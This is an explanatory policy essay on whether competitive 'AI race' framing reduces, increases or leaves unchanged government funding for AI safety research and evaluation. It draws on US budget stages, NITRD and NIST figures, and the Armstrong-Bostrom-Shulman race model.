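# Competitive framing in national AI funding and its effect on safety research

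## What competitive framing is and how public AI money is counted

In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a program that applies AI to science (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The interior secretary tied the program to the need to "win the global race for AI". Congress allocated about $10 million for fiscal year 2026 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, according to a letter from lawmakers (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

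Governments spend AI money on university research, supercomputers, military equipment and, on a much smaller scale, testing AI models and studying how such systems go wrong. Officials often justify this spending by citing rivalry between states, especially the United States and China. That reasoning might reduce funding for safety work, increase it, or leave the amount unchanged but redirect the work. Budgets rarely show the effect directly, because governments seldom list safety as a separate item and often spend a different amount than they announce.

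### Terms

Competitive framing, or race rhetoric, presents AI policy as a contest with other states that the country must win or lead. One example is the sentence "America is in a race for global technology dominance" in the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) from NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research and adds up its funding. Security framing presents AI policy as protection against threats such as cyberattack, biological weapons or hostile states. An official uses security framing when asking for money to find out whether a chatbot could help an amateur grow a pathogen.

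The two overlap when the threat is a rival government, and officials may use both to argue for the same item. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement and standards agency. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) justifies a larger budget for CAISI by citing American "dominance over foreign competitors" and, in the next bullet point, the need to test for chemical and biological threats.

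Capability spending is public money meant to build, train, host or apply AI systems, including money for computing power and data. A clear example is the $1.2 billion that the President requested for AI supercomputers at the Energy Department, as FedScoop reported. Safety research is work on making AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, and on preventing serious harm from them. An example is a university project that traces which parts of a model's internal computation produce a false answer. Evaluation means testing AI models to measure what they can do and what risks they pose. For example, a laboratory might give a model a series of hacking tasks and record how many it completes.

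In practice, safety research is hard to separate from work that advances AI capabilities. The work that NITRD lists under AI includes benchmarks "to spur AI development", and safety testers can use a benchmark of hacking skill to detect a danger while developers use it as a target.

### The stages of public money

American money passes through five stages, and a figure from one stage can differ from the figure at the next by billions of dollars.

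A strategy sets priorities but does not itself provide funding. In September 2025 the White House sent agencies a memo listing its research priorities for fiscal year 2027 (FY2027, which began on October 1, 2026). AI and quantum computing came first, and the memo warned that "American dominance is not guaranteed" (quoted in Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities*, 2025). Strategies sometimes include spending targets, but these can go unmet for years. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, set a target of $32 billion for AI research. Three years later the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a think tank that itself argues in strongly competitive terms, put actual spending at roughly $3 billion.

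The President's budget request is a proposal that Congress may change. For FY2027 the President requested about $3.96 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research and had received $8.75 billion the year before. House appropriators proposed $7 billion and Senate appropriators about $8.83 billion, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. In early December 2026 the two chambers had still not agreed, and agencies were running on a stopgap law due to expire on December 11.

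An authorization is a law that permits a program and may set a spending ceiling, but it provides no money. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a guide written for Congress, explains that lawmakers may fund an authorized program below the stated amount or not at all, even where the law authorizes "not less than" a given sum. An agency may also spend money that Congress appropriates for something it never authorized. CAISI had its $10 million before any law established it by name. A House committee advanced a bill to establish it and authorize its funding only in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

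An appropriation is the law that provides the money, usually for one fiscal year. Even for appropriations, the headline figure can be misleading. The majority on the Senate Appropriations Committee presented NIST's $1.85 billion for FY2026 as money "to maintain U.S. leadership" in fields such as quantum science and AI. By Gates and Szakal's breakdown, $663 million of that went to projects that members of Congress had picked for particular communities. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

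Outturn is a British budget term for what an agency has actually spent by the end of the year. In the United States, the executive branch reviews agencies' spending plans after Congress has approved the money, and some of it may never be spent. NSF finished FY2026 with $1 billion unspent, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026). The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026), reported a larger figure, $1.4 billion in research money that NSF had withheld against Congress's intention, or about one-fifth of its main research budget.

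The United Kingdom sets budgets for several years at a time. In a spending review, the finance ministry (HM Treasury) judges departments' bids against the government's priorities and gives each department separate limits for day-to-day spending and for capital, meaning investment in things such as roads, hospitals or a supercomputer. The government's explainer *What is a Spending Review?* (2024) promised day-to-day budgets for three years and capital budgets for five, with a new review every two years. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets until 2028-29 and capital budgets until 2029-30. A British AI announcement may therefore give a total for several years, and it may restate money that a review had already allocated. Comparing such a total with a one-year American appropriation would overstate annual British spending several times over.

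### What an announced sum may contain

Some of the money in AI funding announcements comes from existing budgets. The Energy Department had offered about $614 million under the Genesis Mission by mid-2026, most of it from the department's regular annual budget, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the larger sum announced in July would also come from existing agencies, and that total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. Announcements may also include money for years that Congress has not yet funded. The military's contribution to the same program included more than $1.3 billion for FY2027, according to GovConWire.

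Other sums are ceilings. The FY2026 instructions to NIST, which Federal Budget IQ reproduced, reserve "no less than $55,000,000" for its AI work and "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI. NIST could give CAISI less than $10 million and still follow the instructions, as long as it put at least $55 million toward AI work as a whole.

Private contributions also complicate the total because companies often give services instead of cash. IBM's contribution to Genesis was access to quantum computers, worth up to $50 million over five years. The White House described its figure as federal commitments, so it should exclude IBM's contribution, but anyone who adds up every sum in the press coverage would count both.

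Official tables can also mix the stages. NITRD's tables give about $4.2 billion of AI research for FY2025 and $2.8 billion for FY2026, which looks like a cut of one-third, but the FY2025 figure is based on money that Congress had appropriated, while the FY2026 figure is only the President's request. NITRD says part of the drop arises because final amounts tend to exceed requests in priority fields. The tables also do not show how much was spent. The column headed "actual" gives final budget authority, which is permission to spend.

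### The safety share

The simplest measure of how a government divides its AI money is the safety share:

safety share = S / (S + C)

Here S is money for safety research and evaluation, and C is capability spending, both for the same body, period and budget stage. Some items are hard to assign to S or C because they serve both purposes, such as cyber defense, reliability research, or a computing center that safety researchers may share with other users.

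Suppose a government spends $1,000 million on AI, with $40 million going to work everyone would call safety or evaluation and $700 million to work everyone would call capability. The remaining $260 million consists of $60 million for reliability research, $100 million for cyber defense and $100 million for a computing center where safety researchers use a tenth of the hours. Each row of the table adds something to the row above it.

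| What counts as safety | S ($ million) | C ($ million) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed safety and evaluation only | 40 | 960 | 4% |
| Plus reliability research | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Plus cyber defense | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Plus a tenth of the computing center | 210 | 790 | 21% |
| Plus the rest of the computing center | 300 | 700 | 30% |

The share ranges from 4% to 30% for the same spending, depending on the definition. The definition can also determine whether the share rises or falls over time. If cyber defense funding doubles to $200 million the next year and everything else stays the same, the total becomes $1,100 million. The share then falls from 4% to 3.6% on the narrowest count but rises from 20% to 27% on the count that includes reliability and cyber defense. This matters especially when comparing framings, because a government that talks about security may well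 put its new money into cyber defense.

The American figures do not allow a proper calculation of the share of AI funding that goes to safety research. NITRD's $2.8 billion for FY2026 consists of $1,834 million in a core AI category and $989 million of AI-related work in other categories, and neither part has a line for safety. The core category combines research on the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems with research on better learning, planning and reasoning. Cyber security has its own category, with $502.9 million requested, of which agencies classed $65.6 million as relevant to AI. The closest figure to a budget line for evaluation is NIST's $47.8 million share of the core category, which is 1.7% of the $2.8 billion total. It is a weak proxy because NIST also does AI work unrelated to safety, and other agencies fund safety research that the tables do not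 identify.

The scope of the counts also changes. An earlier NITRD count, presented as nondefense research, put FY2024 AI funding at just under $3.0 billion. The May 2026 tables put funding for the same year at $3.9 billion, including $682 million of military research in the core category alone.

### Displacement and the missing comparison

Displacement means that competitive framing causes safety work to receive less money or to be redirected to other purposes. It can take three forms, each of which appears differently in a budget.

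The mildest effect is a fall in safety's share of funding. If safety money grows from $40 million to $50 million while total AI funding doubles from $500 million to $1 billion, safety's share drops from 8% to 5%. Safety researchers have more to spend, but they may still fall behind if the testing needed grows with the number and power of AI systems.

A harsher form appears when a government cuts safety budget lines, or holds them flat, while other AI lines grow. NSF offers a parallel from outside AI safety. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, a science policy newsletter, compared the agency's research account in FY2024 and FY2026, when it totaled $7,176.5 million in both years. Within that account, a new technology directorate grew by 46%, while the six older research directorates lost 16%, or $860 million. The new directorate's gain covered only about a third of that loss, and most of the rest went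 to other parts of the agency. Similarly, when a safety line shrinks while a capability line grows, the capability line may not have received all the money that safety lost.

The last form of displacement does not show up in safety's share of funding. Safety money stays level or even rises, but its purpose changes. For example, a testing team might stop studying whether models obey their operators and instead measure how far a rival country's models lag behind. Detecting this requires looking at what the staff test and publish, and at the instructions attached to the money.

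A small safety share does not by itself show that competitive framing displaced safety research. Testing a model may cost far less than building the computers that run it, so 2% could be ample in one country and 10% too little in another. The share may also have been just as small before anyone spoke of a race. Showing displacement would require comparing actual safety spending with what the same government would have spent under another framing, which nobody can observe.

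In the invented budget above, the government spends $40 million of its $1,000 million on undisputed safety work. Whether race rhetoric raised or lowered that amount depends on what the government would have spent without it, which the published budget doesn't show. If the government would have spent the same total but given 8% to safety, safety work would have received $80 million, so the rhetoric reduced its funding by $40 million. But if the rhetoric persuaded the legislature to spend so much, and the total would otherwise have been $300 million, again with 8% for safety, safety work would have received $24 million. In that case the rhetoric increased safety funding by $16 million, even though it halved safety's share of the budget.

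All the substitutes for the missing comparison are imperfect. Researchers can follow a single budget line across a change of government or language, but other things usually change at the same time. They can compare countries, but national accounts rarely match. They can also compare what different institutions proposed for the same line in the same year, which holds more of the background constant. In the case of NIST's FY2026 budget, the administration and the Senate committee both justified AI spending by appealing to American leadership, yet the administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million and Congress refused, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

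People also choose their rhetoric to suit their audience. The House members who wrote to appropriators in April 2026 to ask for more money for testing and evaluation argued that it was critical to "maintaining the United States' edge". If officials and lawmakers often settle on an amount and then look for persuasive wording, a correlation between race rhetoric and allocations would be poor evidence that the rhetoric caused them.

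## Why race rhetoric might reduce, increase or not affect safety funding

Most writers on AI race rhetoric think it does harm, and that safety is among the first things to suffer. A smaller group believes that talk of rivalry can win money for testing when appeals to caution would fail. Political scientists who study budgets give reasons to doubt both views, since in their accounts speeches seldom change spending. Writers in the first two groups rarely discuss appropriations, so their predictions about funding have to be inferred from what they say about regulation, military strategy and lobbying.

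### The case for reduction

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the risks of both an actual race to develop AI and the race narrative. These risks include corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. The paper also looks for other ways to describe the rush toward powerful AI that might encourage cooperation. Legislators hear the race narrative whether or not anyone is racing, so the distinction matters for budgets.

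*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) explains how race rhetoric might affect policy. When officials equate AI leadership with national security, choices that had several reasonable answers become "binary questions of national survival". A legislator who asks whether a safeguard is worthwhile then seems to be asking whether the country should lose. Abiri calls the resulting policy the Regulation Sacrifice: a government gives up oversight now to gain a lead, and expects to use the lead to impose rules later. The policy makes sense only if the lead lasts, if oversight slows developers down, and if speed adds more to security than the lost safeguards did. Abiri disputes all three assumptions. As evidence that a lead may not last, the article reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

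Abiri writes about rules, but the same reasoning applies to some kinds of spending. Research on why models fail produces results slowly, so an official who believes the next few months will settle the contest has a reason to postpone it. Some officials have stated the trade-off openly. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, add that a race gives laboratories an excuse for neglecting safety, and that belief in a race can be self-fulfilling because each side reads the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. The essays in an anthology from the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge likewise warn that the race story obscures the political and economic realities that shape how AI develops.

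*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) makes a more radical charge, that the US-China race "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes this claim, along with passages arguing that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, and that the current race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) is mainly between American companies. Many of the story's promoters also stand to gain from it through investments or lighter regulation.

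Some evidence suggests that China is not racing the United States to AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), which draws on research co-written with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were more focused on running several different AI races. But Abiri finds competitive language in Beijing too, including a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping urged China to take the high ground in core AI technologies. The two-country sprint to AGI therefore looks much more like a fiction than the rivalry as a whole does. A legislature that believes in the sprint will budget for it even if it is false, but in that case giving up any safety work would bring no benefit.

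### A model of a race

The formal argument that competition lowers safety predates the present rivalry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

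A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it holds back, the leader wins, and the second team can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays when

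*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore set its safety at Δ/*e* at most, unless its lead is large enough for it to take every precaution. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If enmity rises to 1, safety halves to 0.3. If the lead then shrinks to 0.05, safety drops to 0.05 and the chance of disaster rises to 95%. A small lead is dangerous because a rival just behind can get in front by giving up very little of its own safety.

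Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
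| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes every case worse, and here so do more teams. Ignorance is the safest condition, which surprised the researchers.

In this model, race rhetoric could raise *e* by convincing decision-makers that a rival's success would be a catastrophe, or it could shrink the lead they believe they have. (The second effect would require extending the model, since in this version the teams know the true lead.) However, a lead can also shrink without any rhetoric, as the American lead did according to Abiri's figures. If politicians talk more about a race because the rival is catching up, a fall in safety effort may come from the narrowing gap rather than from the rhetoric.

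The result about closeness is also less robust than the result about enmity. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can wait to use a risky technology until they understand it better. When the states are only moderately hostile, the one behind uses the technology only if it catches up, so a closer race is more dangerous. When they are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it takes the risk of using the technology while still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In this model, enmity either increases the risk or has no effect on it.

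### Where a legislature differs from a racing team

In the race model, every unit of safety takes away a unit of speed, but public funding does not involve that one-for-one trade-off. If Congress had canceled CAISI's $10 million and given it to the Genesis Mission, that program's announced $5 billion would have grown by 0.2%. A legislature also leaves the choice of precautions to developers and funds tests and research that they may or may not use. The model assumes a single level of enmity and has teams choose once, whereas a legislature has several hundred members who have districts and committees to look after and vote on the money every year.

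The model also leaves out one purpose of safety research, which is to reduce how much precautions set a team back in the race. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by *k* units, the score is *c* − *ks*. Dividing by *k* shows that this is the original race with a maximum capability of μ/*k*, so halving *k* has the same effect as doubling μ. For two teams at full enmity that know everyone's capability, this halving lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. If they know nobody's capability, the chance falls from 50% to zero. On this reading, a legislature that took the model seriously would spend more on safety research as the rivalry grew fiercer. Armstrong and colleagues suggested steering research toward approaches in which taking risks gains a team little.

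In the two-state model, safety investments can increase risk, because a safer technology tempts states to deploy it sooner. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, highlights this paradox. Stafford and colleagues find that it is less of a problem when enmity is high, so it weakens the case for safety research least under the conditions that race rhetoric describes.

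The main weakness of the reduction view is that its evidence mostly concerns rules, which may delay products in a way that university grants do not. A government could repeal every AI regulation and double its testing budget at the same time. Defenders of the view can answer that rules create the demand for tests. If no law requires companies to show that their models are safe, an agency that can test them has a weaker case for funding. Defenders can also cite Abiri's explanation that the Regulation Sacrifice persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want simple stories. Neither group has much reason to fund an office that might embarrass it. This is plausible, but it is still an inference from regulatory policy to funding policy.

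The reduction view predicts that when a government adopts race rhetoric, budget lines for safety and evaluation will shrink, or fall further behind the same body's capability lines than before. It also predicts that when two institutions propose amounts for the same safety line in the same year, the one that talks more about winning will usually propose less. The view would be wrong if, after such a change in rhetoric, safety lines kept pace with capability lines and still funded the same work.

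### The case for an increase

People who want more money for testing can tell officials who talk about winning that testing helps a country win. One version of this argument concerns rivals' products. Transformer reports that David Sacks, as White House AI czar, described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". An official with that goal could use a public laboratory to find faults in Chinese models and warn foreign buyers about them.

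Another version of the argument concerns trust. Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race but still want American leadership, which they define as offering the most capable, safest and most reliable AI. They point out that users do not all choose the smartest system, because they also care about cost, speed and reliability. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong, 2026) makes a related argument that norms and standards are still unsettled and can strengthen the technological position of the country that sets them. A government that accepts this needs people who can measure what a standard requires.

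Testing may also protect secrets. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The companies were practicing distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Arbel and Tokson take this as evidence that a lead does not last and is not worth racing for. Someone who wants to keep the lead could instead take it as a reason to pay government engineers to test AI companies' defenses.

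Some advocates appear to believe both halves of the argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that AI could pose grave threats to national security within two to three years, and that a pause would hand power to adversaries. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed the White House's aim of maintaining American dominance in AI. According to Abiri, Anthropic and OpenAI also called for working more closely with government on security, including federal "capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system". Anthropic has commercial interests too, and the same submission asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment. But its request for stronger federal assessment suggests that it wanted more than to be left alone.

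Others use race rhetoric as a tool. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, described Washington's open secret to Transformer: "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The House letter appealed to America's "edge", but it is unclear from the letter whether its signatories worry more about Beijing or about the models. Their motive may not affect the amount of funding, but it may affect later decisions about what to test.

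A government also has a reason to fund safety that does not depend on salesmanship. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) show that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence, above all that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also make the race extremely dangerous. A state could start a war with its rival or lose control of the system it had built. They conclude that racing is self-defeating. A government that raced anyway would still have a selfish interest in research on control, because it would gain nothing from a system that nobody controlled.

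The most serious objection is that money raised through race rhetoric may pay for something other than safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) compares today's AI evaluation with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped build the first atomic bombs and later worked out how to analyze the risks of nuclear power. Starr wanted a stated limit on acceptable harm that engineers could check a plant against, and for nuclear power he proposed a ceiling of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He did this during an arms race with the Soviet Union and still held that in a democracy experts should measure risks and society should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some safety organizations now invoke an arms race to escape limits of this kind. They keep words such as "safety case" and "red-teaming"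 but loosen their meaning, so that a system can pass its evaluation without meeting any agreed threshold. Spending on this work would still appear in a budget as growth in evaluation. Chatham House (2023) had similarly warned that governments might come to treat ethical principles as a way to get ahead in the race instead of an end in themselves.

Supporters can reply that skills and equipment remain after the argument used to fund them is gone. A team that has learned to test whether a Chinese model would help someone make a pathogen can run the same test on an American one. This reply would be strong if the agency could test American models in depth and publish unwelcome results. But an agency has a reason to avoid both if its funding depends on American models looking better than Chinese ones.

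If this view is right, evaluation funding will grow faster after a government adopts race rhetoric than it did before, and most of the growth will go to work that clearly involves a rival, such as tests of foreign models, security and international standards. The view would be refuted if evaluation budgets stayed flat while race rhetoric and capability spending both surged. Because the prediction is about the amount of funding, not safety's share of it, a single budget could support both this view and the mildest form of displacement.

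### The case for no effect

Political scientists have long found that the best guide to an agency's budget is the budget it had last year. Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky, in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966), studied 56 American civilian agencies between 1947 and 1963 and found that simple rules described most of what the agencies asked for and received. In the plainest version:

request = β × last year's appropriation + a random shock

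appropriation = α × this year's request + a random shock

If an agency usually asks for 10% more than it received last year (β = 1.10) and Congress usually grants 95% of the request (α = 0.95), the appropriation grows by 4.5% a year, ignoring shocks. At that rate, a $10 million appropriation reaches about $12.5 million after five years. Neither equation has a term for speeches, although the period studied included much of the early Cold War. Rhetoric could affect the appropriation only by changing one of the multipliers or causing an unusually large shock.

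Jones and Baumgartner, in *The Politics of Attention* (2005), argue that governments can attend to only a few problems at a time. Most budget lines therefore change little in most years, while a few jump or collapse when an event or a new concern draws attention to them. Practical limits also constrain funding, whatever politicians say. A small testing office cannot hire and train ten times as many specialists in a year, and a tight ceiling on total spending leaves less money for new programs with few defenders.

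On this account, advocates choose a policy first and add the race rhetoric afterwards. Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described advocates who keep a favored solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. AI policy has many examples. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Capelouto (2026) reported in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that by May 2026 China had become an all-purpose argument against slowing down.

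The best evidence that race rhetoric might not affect safety funding is that the same rhetoric has accompanied opposite policies. According to Transformer's history, the Biden administration wanted to beat China to AGI and so restricted exports of advanced chips. The Trump administration also wanted to beat China, but it revoked Biden's executive order on AI and placed more emphasis on spreading American technology abroad. If officials can use "beat China" to justify both programs, their use of the phrase is weak evidence of what they will fund.

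Critics of this position can point out that last year's budget is a poor guide for an office with little budget history. Government offices for testing advanced AI are only a few years old, and framing is most likely to influence the early decisions that set their base budgets. Framing may also affect how officials interpret events. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks took it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. An official who thought mainly about security might have taken the same release as a reason to fund more testing of Chinese models. This is consistent with Jones and Baumgartner's theory that budgets jump when policymakers start attending to a different side of a problem.

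Defenders of the no-effect view can argue that American politicians had talked about a race with China for years before R1's release, so the release better explains what changed that month than the rhetoric does. This is a fair point about timing, but it does not explain why the release led to calls for deregulation in particular.

The view that race rhetoric has no effect on safety funding makes the most exact prediction of the three. If it is right, adding a measure of race rhetoric, such as a count of competitive language in policy documents, should not improve a forecast of a safety budget based on last year's appropriation, the total available to spend and any recent incidents. The view would be wrong if safety budgets with similar starting points and similar incidents repeatedly diverged, in either direction, according to how much their governments talked about a race.

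## American civilian AI research: what was authorized and what was paid

Since 2020, American lawmakers and their advisers have promised civilian AI research far more money than it has received. They often argued that the country needed to lead the world or stay ahead of China. That argument applied most obviously to capability research, so its funding gives a baseline for judging what happened to safety research.

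### Promises from 2020 to 2024

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense policy bill. Its competitive language was mild, with one stated purpose being to "lead the world in the development and use of trustworthy" AI. The Act authorized about $6.3 billion over five years for AI work: $4.8 billion for NSF, $1.15 billion for the Energy Department and $391 million for NIST. It reserved no money for safety research. NIST's share, about 6% of the total, came closest to safety funding because it was for measurement, standards and a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

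The table shows the Act's ceilings for FY2025, the last year it covered, beside NITRD's estimates of core AI research, meaning research whose main subject is AI.

| Agency | Authorized for FY2025 ($ million) | Core AI research, FY2025 estimate ($ million) | Estimate as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 1,055.1 | 549.4 | 52% |
| NIST | 93.7 | 47.1 | 50% |
| Energy Department | 262.2 | 401.1 | 153% |

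The comparison is rough because NITRD counts an agency's core AI research whether or not the agency did it under the Act, and it files some AI work under other headings. Adding that other work brings NIST to $55.5 million, or 59% of its ceiling. Even so, the Department of Energy, which runs the government's largest scientific computers, went well past its ceiling, while NIST, the measurement agency, fell far short.

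NIST had 6.6% of the funding Congress authorized for the three agencies in FY2025, but only 4.7% of their estimated core funding. The President's FY2026 request would raise that share to 6.2%, mainly by cutting NSF's funding by 25% and the Energy Department's by 22%. NIST's own funding would grow by just $0.7 million.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence used much stronger language than the Act, warning in its March 2021 final report that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commission wanted Congress to double nondefense AI research funding every year, from $2 billion in FY2022 to $32 billion in FY2026. In a chapter on establishing "justified confidence" in AI systems, it recommended more federal research on security and robustness and asked NIST to supply metrics and testing tools. It did not set aside a share of the $32 billion for that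 work.

| Fiscal year | Commission's path ($ billion) | NITRD's count of AI research ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 3.1 (actual) |
| 2024 | 8 | 3.0 (enacted) |
| 2025 | 16 | 3.3 (requested) |
| 2026 | 32 | 2.8 (requested, on a later and wider count) |

The gap was wider than the table suggests, because NITRD's counts for FY2023 to FY2025 include military research even though NITRD labeled them nondefense. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* found that the core AI request for FY2025 included $314 million from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and $233 million from the rest of the Pentagon.

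The White House openly justified the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 on competitive grounds, saying in the title of its fact sheet that the law would "Counter China". The law appropriated about $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry but only authorized money for NSF, about $81 billion over five years. It put AI first on a list of key technologies for NSF to pursue. It also directed NIST to support standards for safe and trustworthy AI but did not authorize a separate sum for them.

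| Fiscal year | Authorized for NSF ($ billion) | Provided ($ billion) | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.06 | 58% |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 9.06 | 54% |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.75 | 49% |
| 2027 | 18.9 | 3.96 (requested) | 21% |

The same rhetoric accompanied both halves of the law, so it cannot explain why Congress treated them differently. Chip manufacturers could build large factories in particular districts or take them abroad. NSF spreads its grants across thousands of projects, so Congress could delay the money without canceling anything visible.

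In May 2024 four senators from both parties revived the commission's target. Their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, urged Congress to reach "at least $32 billion per year" for nondefense AI as soon as possible. It proposed funding for the unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, AI testing at NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, but gave no amount for any of these. Safety testing was thus included in a package promoted mainly as support for innovation, as one would expect if competitive framing increases support for safety research. But Congress did not enact the package. For FY2025 it passed a full-year stopgap law that left NSF's total at $9.06 billion, the same as the year before.

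### Looking for safety in the federal accounts

The government's 2019 National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan set out eight strategies. One was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems, and another was to measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks. Reporting spending by strategy could have shown how much went to safety. NITRD describes its accounting as aligned with the strategies, but its tables divide the money by agency and by subject area, such as robotics or large-scale data. They give no yearly total for any strategy, including those on safety and evaluation.

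NITRD's later *2020–2024 Progress Report* uses the 2023 version of the plan, which has nine strategies. According to ExecutiveGov, the report gives examples of agencies' work under each strategy. Such examples can show that an agency funds safety research, but not whether the amount is growing.

The subject areas do little to isolate safety spending either. NITRD's examples of core AI research include security problems specific to AI, such as attackers exploiting flaws in a system's goals. That is safety research, but it shares a budget line with machine vision and chips designed for neural networks. NITRD also reports AI-related cybersecurity research, at $84.4 million in FY2023, $78.9 million in FY2024 and $93.5 million in the FY2025 request. Much of that may pay for using AI to defend computer networks, and the figures do not separate this from work on making AI secure.

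NIST's core AI line is still the best available substitute, despite the weaknesses already noted. The next table, calculated from NITRD's May 2026 tables, compares it with all core AI research outside the Pentagon and DARPA.

| Fiscal year | NIST core AI ($ million) | All core AI outside the Pentagon and DARPA ($ million) | NIST's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 41.6 | 1,555.3 | 2.7% |
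| 2025, estimated | 47.1 | 1,603.6 | 2.9% |
| 2026, requested | 47.8 | 1,251.9 | 3.8% |

The total includes the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Its core AI line rose from $79.9 million to $82.3 million in the FY2026 request, while that of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) fell from $289.2 million to $171.9 million. The administration proposed to protect AI work on measurement and nuclear security much better than AI work in medicine or at universities. If race rhetoric had shifted funding from evaluation to capability, NIST's share should have fallen.

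This comparison sets a request beside earlier appropriations, and Congress often provides more than a President requests. Comparing two requests avoids that problem. President Biden's FY2025 request included $494 million for core AI at NSF, $309 million at NIH and $187 million at the Energy Department, according to Federal Budget IQ's breakdown. President Trump's FY2026 request included $412 million at NSF, $171.9 million at NIH and $313.3 million at the Energy Department. The two accounts may classify some projects differently, especially at the Energy Department. But the NSF and NIH amounts still fall from one request to the next, so the difference in budget stages does not fully explain the reductions.

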